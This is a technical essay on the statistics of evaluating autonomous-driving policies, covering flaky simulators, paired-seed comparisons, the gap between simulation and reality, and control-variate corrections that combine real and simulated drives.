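Software engineers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with nothing changed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), Amini, Naseri and Nejati ran random driving tests ten times each in CARLA and in BeamNG, another driving simulator. They judged each run on lane keeping, distance to other cars, distance to fixed objects and reaching the destination. The last setup in the table used only lane keeping.

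| Simulator and driver | Tests | Tests with changing verdicts, by criterion |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (several networks and a classical controller) | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| CARLA, TransFuser (a single network) | 100 | 0–40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 22–74% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver on an empty one-lane road | 1,000 | 1% |

Amini and colleagues got these percentages even though they used synchronous mode and, in CARLA, fixed the seeds, the traffic-light timing and the types of the other cars. They didn't measure how much each setting helped. The large gap between the two BeamNG setups suggests that removing traffic and other objects reduces flakiness, although the tests differed in other ways too.

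Neither Pylot's networks nor TransFuser showed any randomness of their own, so Amini and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to the simulators and their timing. Both simulators also add random noise to camera images.

Two of the experimenters watched videos of 40 flaky tests. In 28, the drives were plausible but turned out differently between runs. In 11, a car became unstable, for example by spinning around. Only one contained a physical impossibility, in which the streets disappeared. Deleting absurd drives would therefore not solve the problem.

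*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes discarding flaky tests as one of the few remedies in use. This can badly bias a crash estimate. Suppose 90 of 100 scenarios never end in a crash and the other ten do so half the time. The crash rate is 5%, but a tester who repeats each scenario enough times and discards every one with mixed results will estimate a rate of zero.

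Keeping only the worst result from several repeats has the opposite effect. Using the worst of ten repeats, Amini and colleagues found 66 tests in which Pylot came too close to another car, compared with 19 from single runs. This rule is useful for finding bugs, but it greatly overestimates how often the system fails, since a scenario with a 5% chance of a crash would count as a failure 40% of the time with ten repeats.

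Osikowicz and colleagues got similar results with a newer driving network, TransFuser++. They cut the routes of a standard CARLA benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes each and ran the network ten times on each one. The number of violations changed between repeats in 40 scenarios. In one, the car met another at a four-way stop, and different runs ended in a safe crossing, a deadlock, a collision or several collisions.

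The same experimenters ran 200 scenarios ten times each in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator. Every repeat of a scenario gave the same verdict and the same recorded paths for all vehicles. The matching paths are much stronger evidence than the matching verdicts, since ten identical verdicts for one scenario only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 26% of further runs would give a different verdict. The experimenters had to reinitialize MetaDrive before each scenario because it didn't reset properly between them.

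### Averaging does not remove a fault's bias

If a fault occurs in a share q of drives, the average return approaches

(1 − q) × V_clean + q × V_faulty

where V_clean and V_faulty are the expected returns without and with the fault. The bias is q(V_faulty − V_clean), which doesn't depend on the number of drives. Suppose the simulator loses a braking command in 1% of drives, and 20% of those drives end in a crash. If the crash probability is otherwise 0.1%, the observed rate approaches 0.3%. After 100,000 drives, the 95% interval runs from about 0.27% to 0.33% and excludes the correct answer.

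Even errors that average to zero can bias a crash probability. Suppose a car should pass a parked van with 5 cm to spare, and simulator timing shifts it sideways by a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 cm. The car will hit the van in 4.8% of drives. With a standard deviation of 0.7 cm, it would practically never do so. Averaging over many drives would recover the car's intended path but not the intended crash rate of zero.

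Some faults occur in every run. In the most variable scenario that Osikowicz and colleagues found, a bug let the car drive through a street barrier in all ten repeats, and the number of collisions CARLA recorded varied from zero to five. More repeats would make the average more precise, but the count would still be meaningless. Running the scenario in a second simulator might expose such a bug. *Simulator Ensembles* describes a method that runs tests in two simulators and prioritizes results on which they agree, though agreement can't rule out a fault that both share.

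If computer load affects how often the car crashes, the load must be the same in the critic's training and the rollouts, as must the discount and the time limit. The load may differ because training often runs many copies of a simulator at once and a tester may run just one.

### Spread in published scores

CARLA benchmarks usually report a *driving score*, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for violations. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that because the penalties multiply, a car with a constant rate of violations can lower its score by driving farther. Scores from short and long routes are therefore not directly comparable.

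One changed outcome can matter in a close comparison. If a collision multiplies a route's score by 0.6, one extra collision on 220 otherwise perfect routes lowers the average by 0.18 points. *MOVER* (2026) tested a planning method on Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with 220 short routes. Three separately trained models had a mean score of 96.52 and a standard deviation of 0.65. The published score of the system it builds on was 96.34, which is lower by 0.18, about the effect of one such collision. When *MOVER* re-ran that system, it scored 95.35. This 0.99 difference between two evaluations of the same system is larger than the new method's average gain of 0.60 over its closest control.

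The spread across trained models combines differences between policies with variation in the simulator. A critic evaluates one frozen policy, so only the simulator's variation affects its reference value. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) shows how much policies can differ, even in MetaDrive. Two repetitions of the same training method differed by 7 to 8 percentage points in their rate of catastrophic outcomes. Individual models had rates from 0% to 50%, with a standard deviation of about 12 points at each difficulty level. Each rate was measured over 50 episodes, and sampling error at that size can account for a standard deviation of at most 7 points, so most of the variance came from differences between the policies.

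Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) found in *Beyond Infraction Scores* that a fixed traffic seed still doesn't reproduce a run in CARLA, so they treat every run as an independent draw and include the variation in their intervals.

### Precise scores for a few routes

Repeating a fixed set of routes measures performance on those routes. Suppose a tester drives 10 routes 100 times each, expected return varies across routes with a standard deviation of 3, and returns on the same route have a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of the mean return is 0.06 for these ten routes, but 0.95 for routes in general by the two-level variance formula. The second figure assumes that the routes are a random sample, but benchmark designers usually choose them for difficulty or length.

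Repeated runs from the same starting seeds can miss most of the variation in results. In an experiment outside driving, *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) counted how many tasks a program solved. The standard deviation was 0.19 tasks across repeats from one fixed draw of starting seeds and 2.24 tasks across different draws. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and text, also warns that repeated runs omit the largest source of uncertainty in its scores, the choice of test items.

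Published driving evaluations divide their drives in very different ways.

| Evaluation | Routes or scenarios | Trained models | Drives of each per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ensemble Diffusion*, Longest6 benchmark | 36 | 3 | 9 |
| *MOVER*, Bench2Drive | 220 | 3 | 1 |
| *Vision–Language Signals*, MetaDrive | 50 | 3 to 10 | 1 |
| Osikowicz and colleagues, CARLA | 128 | 1 | 10 |

The first row comes from *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025). It covers 972 drives on only 36 routes, all in towns where the models had trained. Even if all 972 drives were independent and free of crashes, they would only support the claim that the crash probability is below about 0.3%.

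Repeated runs add less information when only the policy reacts. In *V-Max*, Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that completes 97.4% of recorded traffic scenes in the Waymax simulator. If the other cars replay their recorded movements and the policy always takes the same action in the same state, running a scene again mainly checks for faults, and the precision of the completion rate depends on the number of scenes.

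### Comparing policies on the same seeds

Using *common random numbers* means testing two policies in the same traffic, with the same seeds, and averaging the difference between their returns. For policies A and B, the variance of one difference is

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ is the correlation between their returns. If both standard deviations are 3, independent drives give a variance of 18. With ρ = 0.8 it falls to 3.6, so the tester needs 360 pairs instead of 1,800 for a standard error of 0.1. The expected difference is the same either way.

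Running A and B on the same seeds also helps when comparing crash rates. Suppose A crashes in 0.3% of drives, B crashes in 0.2%, and both crash on 0.18% of seeds. The shared crashes cancel in the difference between the two rates, which reduces its variance by a factor of 3.6 compared with independent drives.

*MOVER* compares driving models with their closest controls over three pairs of training runs with matched seeds. Its models score 0.35 to 1.10 points higher, but the 95% interval for the average gain runs from −0.47 to 1.67. The reported spreads imply that pairing cut the variance of the difference by about two-thirds. The interval is still wide because, with only three pairs, the t-distribution multiplies the standard error by 4.3 instead of the large-sample 1.96. With five pairs and the same mean and spread, the interval would have excluded zero.

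Unintended variation limits the benefit of pairing. If a seed determines only half the variance of each policy's returns, and the rest is independent between runs, ρ cannot exceed 0.5 and pairing saves at most half the drives. Running each seed twice with the same policy, as described earlier, shows in advance whether pairing is worthwhile.

Traffic can also diverge because the policies drive differently. If A overtakes a lorry and B stays behind it, they soon meet different cars. If the simulator draws all its random numbers from one sequence, one extra car near A uses up a number and shifts all the later ones, so a lorry that brakes hard in A's drive may not brake in B's. Giving each car its own sequence prevents this shift, but the situations still grow less alike during the drive. If one policy does well in the traffic where the other does badly, the correlation can become negative, and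 pairing then increases the variance.

Even where seeds don't reproduce a run, both policies should drive the same routes, because differences in difficulty between routes still cancel.

### What a report must state

Another tester can reproduce a reference value only if the report gives:

- the exact policy, including any random exploration, and the versions of the simulator and its game engine
- the step length, synchronous or asynchronous mode, all seeds and the traffic manager's settings
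- the hardware and its load during the runs
- the routes or starting states, how the tester chose them, and the number of seeds and repeats for each
- the discount, the time limit, the definition of failure and whether a crash ends the drive
- any excluded or repeated drives, with the reasons
- the results of running the same seeds twice
- the standard error, and whether it covers only the listed routes or a wider population.

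Reports should list individual results, such as collisions and stops, alongside the average score, because the average can hide opposite behaviour. In a scenario that Bulat and colleagues designed, two parked cars left a gap too narrow to pass safely. One driving network hit them in all 12 runs and averaged 52.2 points, while another stopped in all 12 and averaged 40.6. Bulat and colleagues published the records of all their test campaigns so that others can check such results.

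## Comparisons of simulated results with track and road tests

A repeatable simulator can still produce results that differ from those on the road. Testers measure this error by running the same policy in the same scenario in simulation and with a real car, then comparing the outcomes. A pass in simulation and a failure in reality is *false confidence*, and the reverse is a *false alarm*.

Few studies count how often simulated and real tests disagree. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Of these, 132 compared simulation with reality directly, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. The review calls for benchmarks that publish the full table of passes and failures in both simulation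 and reality.

### A hesitant pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a Lincoln sedan running Apollo, an open-source driving system, at a test site in California and in a detailed digital copy of the site. The car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, pauses and walks on. Cases differ only in when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before pausing, and how long they pause. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. In simulation, 2% of 1,294 cases were unsafe.

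Fremont and colleagues tested two of the unsafe cases and five of the safe ones on the track, where a motorized platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. They did 23 test runs in total.

| Result in simulation | Track runs that were unsafe | Track runs that were safe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 5 | 3 |
| Safe (5 cases) | 1 | 14 |

The results agreed in 19 of 23 runs. They agreed in 62.5% of the unsafe cases (95% binomial interval 24% to 91%) and 93.3% of the safe ones (68% to almost 100%). The intervals are wide because there were so few runs.

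The one case of false confidence could matter more than the three false alarms, because safe cases are much more common. If the same percentages applied to all 1,294 simulated cases, 7.8% of real runs would be unsafe, about four times the simulated rate, and about 84% of those unsafe runs would come from cases that looked safe in simulation. These estimates are probably too high, because Fremont and colleagues deliberately chose three of the five safe cases to be close to unsafe ones, and the case of false confidence was among those three. In that run the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

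The recorded data pointed to planning as the cause of four of the six unsafe runs, in which the software kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In another run, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The only collision followed a perception failure, in which the software did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

These faults explain why the car drove unsafely, but not why the simulated results differed from the track results. The dummy's timing may have contributed, because the track crew started it by hand when a countdown ended. To allow for this, Fremont and colleagues extracted the actual timing from four track runs and simulated each run five more times. The average mismatch between the real and simulated paths was still 3.5 to 6.4 times the mismatch among the repeated simulations, so neither the dummy's timing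 nor nondeterminism explains most of the difference. The simulated car also turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly.

Setting up this one scenario took about eight people half a day, and around 25 runs took another half day.

### Matching failure rates with no matching failures

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) avoided much of this cost by using a small car on indoor tracks. They tested two driving systems. One is a neural network that steers from camera images and was trained on real ones. The other is a modular system that finds obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them. Besides full simulation, they used *mixed reality*, in which the real car drives on real sensor data with virtual objects added.

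The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the road.

| System and scenario | Real car | Full simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
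| Modular system, hard obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The real car failed in 7 of 29 runs and the simulated car in 5 of 29, but no combination of system and scenario produced failures in both. Comparing only the totals would hide this mismatch. Mixed reality matched the real failure count in every row, though 4 failures in 8 runs is compatible with any failure rate from 16% to 84%.

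### Missing sensor defects

The camera network's false alarms came from the simulated images. When Lambertenghi and colleagues fed those images to the real car, it also failed in all five runs with the hard obstacles. In the unfamiliar room, the simulation missed failures that occurred with the real car, probably because the simulated images didn't show the differences in appearance that caused them.

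Giving the modular system's planner the exact positions of the obstacles removed sensing from the test. The real car then completed all eight runs with the hard obstacles, as the simulated car did, and the distance between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. This suggests that the earlier gap came from the simulated depth sensor, which was too clean to reproduce the real sensor's errors. The evidence is thin, however, because even if sensing made no difference, all four failures in the 16 real runs would fall by chance among the eight with the real sensor 3.8% of the time.

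### Simplified vehicle dynamics

The same experiment measured how the real and simulated cars responded to identical commands. In left turns, the real car's turning radius was 1.79 metres and the simulated car's was 0.81 metres smaller. In right turns, the difference was 0.16 metres, perhaps because the model had been calibrated on right turns. The real car needed 18 cm to brake, and the simulated car needed about 2 cm less. The acceleration results are hard to interpret because the simulated car reportedly travelled 30% farther in three seconds at a 70% lower average speed.

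Feedback reduces the effect of such errors because the controller corrects the steering when the car drifts off course. When both cars steered towards set waypoints, their paths differed by 7 to 13 cm on most routes and by 38 cm on one with sharp turns. In the test with exact obstacle positions, the errors in vehicle motion changed no outcome, but the car was slow and had room to correct itself. In an emergency stop from highway speed, a 10% error in a 40-metre braking distance is 4 metres, which can decide whether the car crashes.

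### Traffic that replays a recording

Many simulators make the surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded movements, whatever the tested car does. If the tested car changes lanes in front of a recorded lorry, the lorry will not brake, and the simulator may report a crash that a real driver would have prevented. The opposite error is also possible, because a lorry that braked for the original car will brake again at the same moment, even if the tested car is somewhere else, and may leave a gap that would not exist on the road.

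*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used nuPlan, a large set of recorded drives, to compare such non-reactive tests with simulations in which the other cars react. In scenes at intersections, the correlation between the two kinds of test was about 0.43 for how often the car came within one second of a collision, so the non-reactive results accounted for only 18% of the variation in the reactive ones. For errors in the car's path near long vehicles, the correlation was 0.79. Non-reactive traffic therefore seems to be a worse substitute for reactive traffic when measuring safety than when measuring path error, although the two figures come from different types of scene.

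The missing reactions may not account for all of this difference. In an open-loop test, the tested car's choices do not affect what it sees next, so small mistakes can't build up as they would on a real drive. Both tests are simulations, so the correlations show how much the type of test matters but not which type is closer to real driving.

### Unrealistic drivers

Simulated traffic that responds to the car can still respond incorrectly. Hart and Knoll (2020), in *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, studied how much a learned policy depends on other drivers' behaviour. Their car had to merge onto a highway, and after training it crashed in 48% of episodes.

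Before letting the policy drive, the program tested variations in which one nearby car at a time braked at 2 m/s², held its speed or accelerated at 2 m/s² for one second, without reacting to other traffic. The policy drove only if none of these variations ended in a crash; otherwise, a rule-based driver took over. With this check, the learned policy drove 76% of the time, and no collisions occurred in 250 episodes. By the zero-crash rule, the combined system's crash probability was below about 1.2%.

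The "actual world" in the experiment was a simulation with rule-based drivers, so the result doesn't measure how much an unrealistic driver model shifts a crash rate. It does suggest that a tester can look for this problem without a track by repeating the rollouts with several plausible driver models and reporting the range of crash rates. If the rate is 0.1% with drivers who always make room and 0.5% with drivers who sometimes don't, the choice of model matters far more than the sampling error in either figure. The range will be too narrow if all the models share the same mistake.

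### Scenarios at the wrong frequency

A simulator can give the correct crash probability in every scenario and still give the wrong overall crash rate if the scenarios are more or less frequent than on real roads. In the importance-sampling example, the braking lorry appeared in 1% of drives and the crash rate was 0.1%. If the lorry appears in 3% of real drives, the real crash rate is 0.3%. The tester can correct for this by giving each simulated crash a weight of 3, but has to know how often the lorry appears in real drives.

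The 2% rate of unsafe cases in the pedestrian study depends on how Fremont and colleagues sampled the pedestrian's behaviour. They drew the starting delay evenly from 7 to 15 seconds, the walking distance from 4 to 7 metres and the pause from 1 to 3 seconds. This is a sensible way to search for failures, but the percentage would be a real failure rate only if actual pedestrians' behaviour had the same distribution.

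### Simulators built from recorded drives

Newer simulators use neural networks to rebuild recorded scenes and produce camera images from positions the original car never occupied. This should reduce the visual errors that misled the small car's camera network. Luo and colleagues, who work mainly at NVIDIA, compared an internal simulator of this kind with real drives under the same policy, using 138 paired drives at intersections and 75 on curved roads. The correlation between simulation and reality was above 0.9 for both the nearest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the lane's centre.

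These are good results, but they come from the company's own simulator and have not been replicated independently. They also concern average distances, not crashes. Because the same policy drove on the road and in simulation, the simulated car may often have stayed close to the recorded path, where the simulator has the most information. A new policy that leaves this path would be a harder test.

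Video models that generate the next images from a robot's actions are easier to set up, because a picture or a text prompt can be enough to create a scene. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) warn that these models still invent things and have difficulty with real-world motion, and recommend paired tests for them too. Image-quality scores are not enough. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* points out that better images may leave a car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error may change whether it passes a test.

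### Correcting a simulated average with a few real tests

A tester who has some paired tests can use them to correct a much larger set of simulated drives. Let F be the result of a real drive and G the result of the simulated drive in the same scenario. With n pairs and k further simulated drives, the *control-variate* estimate of the real average is

V̂ = F̄ + β(Ḡ_extra − Ḡ_pairs)

where F̄ is the average of the real results, Ḡ_pairs the average of their simulated partners, and Ḡ_extra the average of the further simulated drives. If the tester draws all the scenarios from the same distribution, the two simulated averages have the same expected value. Their difference is then zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any β fixed in advance, however wrong the simulator is.

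Suppose 50 real drives have an average return of 15.1, simulations of the same 50 scenarios average 15.6, and 10,000 further simulated drives average 16.0. The 50 scenarios were apparently harder than usual. With β = 0.8, the corrected estimate is 15.1 + 0.8 × (16.0 − 15.6) = 15.42.

To find the best β, suppose that k is so large that Ḡ_extra has no sampling error. The variance of the estimate is then

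Var(V̂) = (σ_F² − 2β Cov(F, G) + β²σ_G²)/n

This is smallest at β = Cov(F, G)/σ_G². Substituting this value, and writing the covariance as ρσ_Fσ_G, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results, gives

Var(V̂) = (1 − ρ²)σ_F²/n

Without the simulator, the variance would be σ_F²/n, so each real test is now worth 1/(1 − ρ²) ordinary ones.

| Correlation | Remaining variance | Value of one real test |
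|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 9.75% | 10.3 |

With k simulated drives and n real ones, the factor becomes 1 − ρ²k/(k + n), as Luo and colleagues prove, and the best β is multiplied by k/(k + n). Ten simulated drives for each real one give 91% of the possible reduction.

The correlation doesn't depend on the simulator's average error. If a simulator overstated every return by exactly 2, the correlation would be 1 and the correction would be perfect. Error that varies unpredictably from one scenario to the next is what limits the method.

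Random traffic limits how closely even a perfect simulator's returns can correlate with those of real drives. In the earlier example, values varied between starting states with a variance of 9, and returns from the same state varied with a variance of 4. One real drive and one independent simulated drive from the same state then have a correlation of 9/13, or 0.69, which makes each real test worth 1.9 real tests without simulation. If the tester averages many simulated drives for each real one, the correlation rises to √(9/13), or 0.83, and each real test is worth 3.25. No simulator can do better in this example unless it reproduces the random events of the particular real drive.

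### Results with real cars and robots

Luo and colleagues applied the correction to their real drives.

| Measure | Real drives | Further simulated drives | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest vehicle, intersections | 138 | 781 | 82.9% |
| Nearest vehicle, curved roads | 75 | 423 | 69.5% |
| Distance from lane centre, intersections | 138 | 781 | 81.7% |
| Distance from lane centre, curved roads | 75 | 423 | 74.3% |

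For the nearest vehicle at intersections, a tester without the simulator would need 807 real drives to match the precision of these 138. More simulated drives would help further, because even a perfect correlation can't reduce the variance by more than 85% with these numbers. (For the last row, the published variances imply a 92% reduction. That is above the limit, so one of them is probably a misprint.)

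The same method barely helped with a four-legged robot that had to walk at a commanded speed. The correlation between simulated and real speed errors was only 0.07, and 400 further simulations reduced the variance by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a small model that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed, which raised the correlation to 0.62.

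They say that reaching this precision without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the pairs used for training. By their formula, 145 pairs can replace 200 real tests, and the 50 training pairs bring the total to 195. The measured variance fell by 6%, which is worth about 13 extra real tests. Training on related data from elsewhere avoids the need for the 50 extra pairs, and this worked in their nuPlan experiments.

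### Intervals with a guarantee

The tester has to estimate the variances and correlation in the control-variate formula from a small number of pairs. Badithela and colleagues object that this may make the confidence intervals too narrow. Their alternative, SureSim, uses *prediction-powered inference*, a method for combining a few reliable measurements with many easily obtained predictions. SureSim fixes β at 1, so it adds the average difference between real and simulated results to the simulated average. It computes a guaranteed interval with the betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas.

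Fixing β at 1 can make the estimate worse when the correlation is weak. If real and simulated scores have the same variance, the difference F − G has a variance of 2(1 − ρ)σ_F², which is smaller than the variance of the real scores alone only if the correlation ρ is above 0.5. With the best β, a weak correlation doesn't help, but it doesn't make the estimate worse.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picks up objects. They had 120 real objects, drew 60 at a time for the paired tests, and used hundreds or thousands of other objects in simulation only.

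| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Real tests saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one object, five positions | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General policy, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General policy, three positions | about −0.05 | none |

At these correlations, the control-variate formula gives savings of about 48% and 34%. The actual savings are only a little more than half as large, largely because the method uses a guaranteed interval and a fixed β. In the experiment with one object, each "test" was the average of five real trials, so the 60 pairs took 300 trials.

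The last two rows come from the same robot, policy and simulator. The correlation of 0.59 came largely from the fourth starting position, which was harder than the others both in simulation and in reality. Among the three easier positions, the simulated score did not predict the real one at all. A driving simulator could similarly show a good overall correlation because dense traffic is harder than an open road both in simulation and in reality, without predicting which drives in dense traffic go wrong. Testers should therefore also measure the correlation within each type of scenario.

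Badithela and colleagues replaced the real robot with a second simulation that had different lighting, so they could measure how often the intervals contain the true average. The correlation between the two simulations' results was about 0.97. SureSim always gave narrower intervals than testing without the extra simulations, but the coverage of the control-variate intervals could fall as the number of simulations grew. The researchers had only 400 held-out tests to determine the true average, so the measured coverage is imprecise.

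Both corrections also require the extra simulated scenarios to come from the same distribution as the paired ones. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this because they took most of their simulated objects from a public collection. In the driving example, if busier traffic in the extra drives lowered their average return by 0.4, the estimate would be too low by 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32.

### Too few crashes to learn from

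For a car that crashes in 1 of 1,000 drives, 82% of batches of 200 pairs contain no real crash. In those batches, the estimated covariance, β and the estimated variance are all zero, so the normal interval has zero width no matter how many simulated drives the tester adds.

Larger batches help less than the table of correlations might suggest. If real and simulated crashes are equally rare, the correlation is roughly the share of real crashes that also happen in the paired simulation. If half of them do, each real drive gives as much information as 1.33 real drives without a paired simulation. Estimating the crash probability with a relative standard error of 10% would still take about 75,000 real drives, instead of 99,900.

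Choosing tests by hand can also make the correlation higher than it would be across all the simulated cases. In the 23 track runs with the pedestrian, the correlation between unsafe results in simulation and on the track was 0.61, which would make each track run worth 1.6 runs without simulation. But for about a third of those runs, Fremont and colleagues chose cases that were unsafe in simulation. If such cases made up only 2% of the runs, as in their full simulated set, and track results agreed with simulation at the same rates, the correlation would be 0.29 and each track run would be worth 1.1.

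Simulation does not reduce the number of real drives needed to put an upper limit on the crash probability. The real crash probability is at most the simulated one plus the probability of a crash that happens only in reality. By the zero-crash rule, limiting that second probability to 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 pairs of simulated and real drives without such a crash. If none of those 2,995 real drives ends in a crash, they support the same limit on the real crash probability without the simulator.

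Fremont and colleagues chose track tests close to simulated crashes. Choosing tests this way produces more failures per day of testing and can reveal false alarms and borderline cases of false confidence. But if the simulator omits a hazard, the scenarios in which it matters may look perfectly safe in simulation, so a tester using this method would have no reason to try them on the track.
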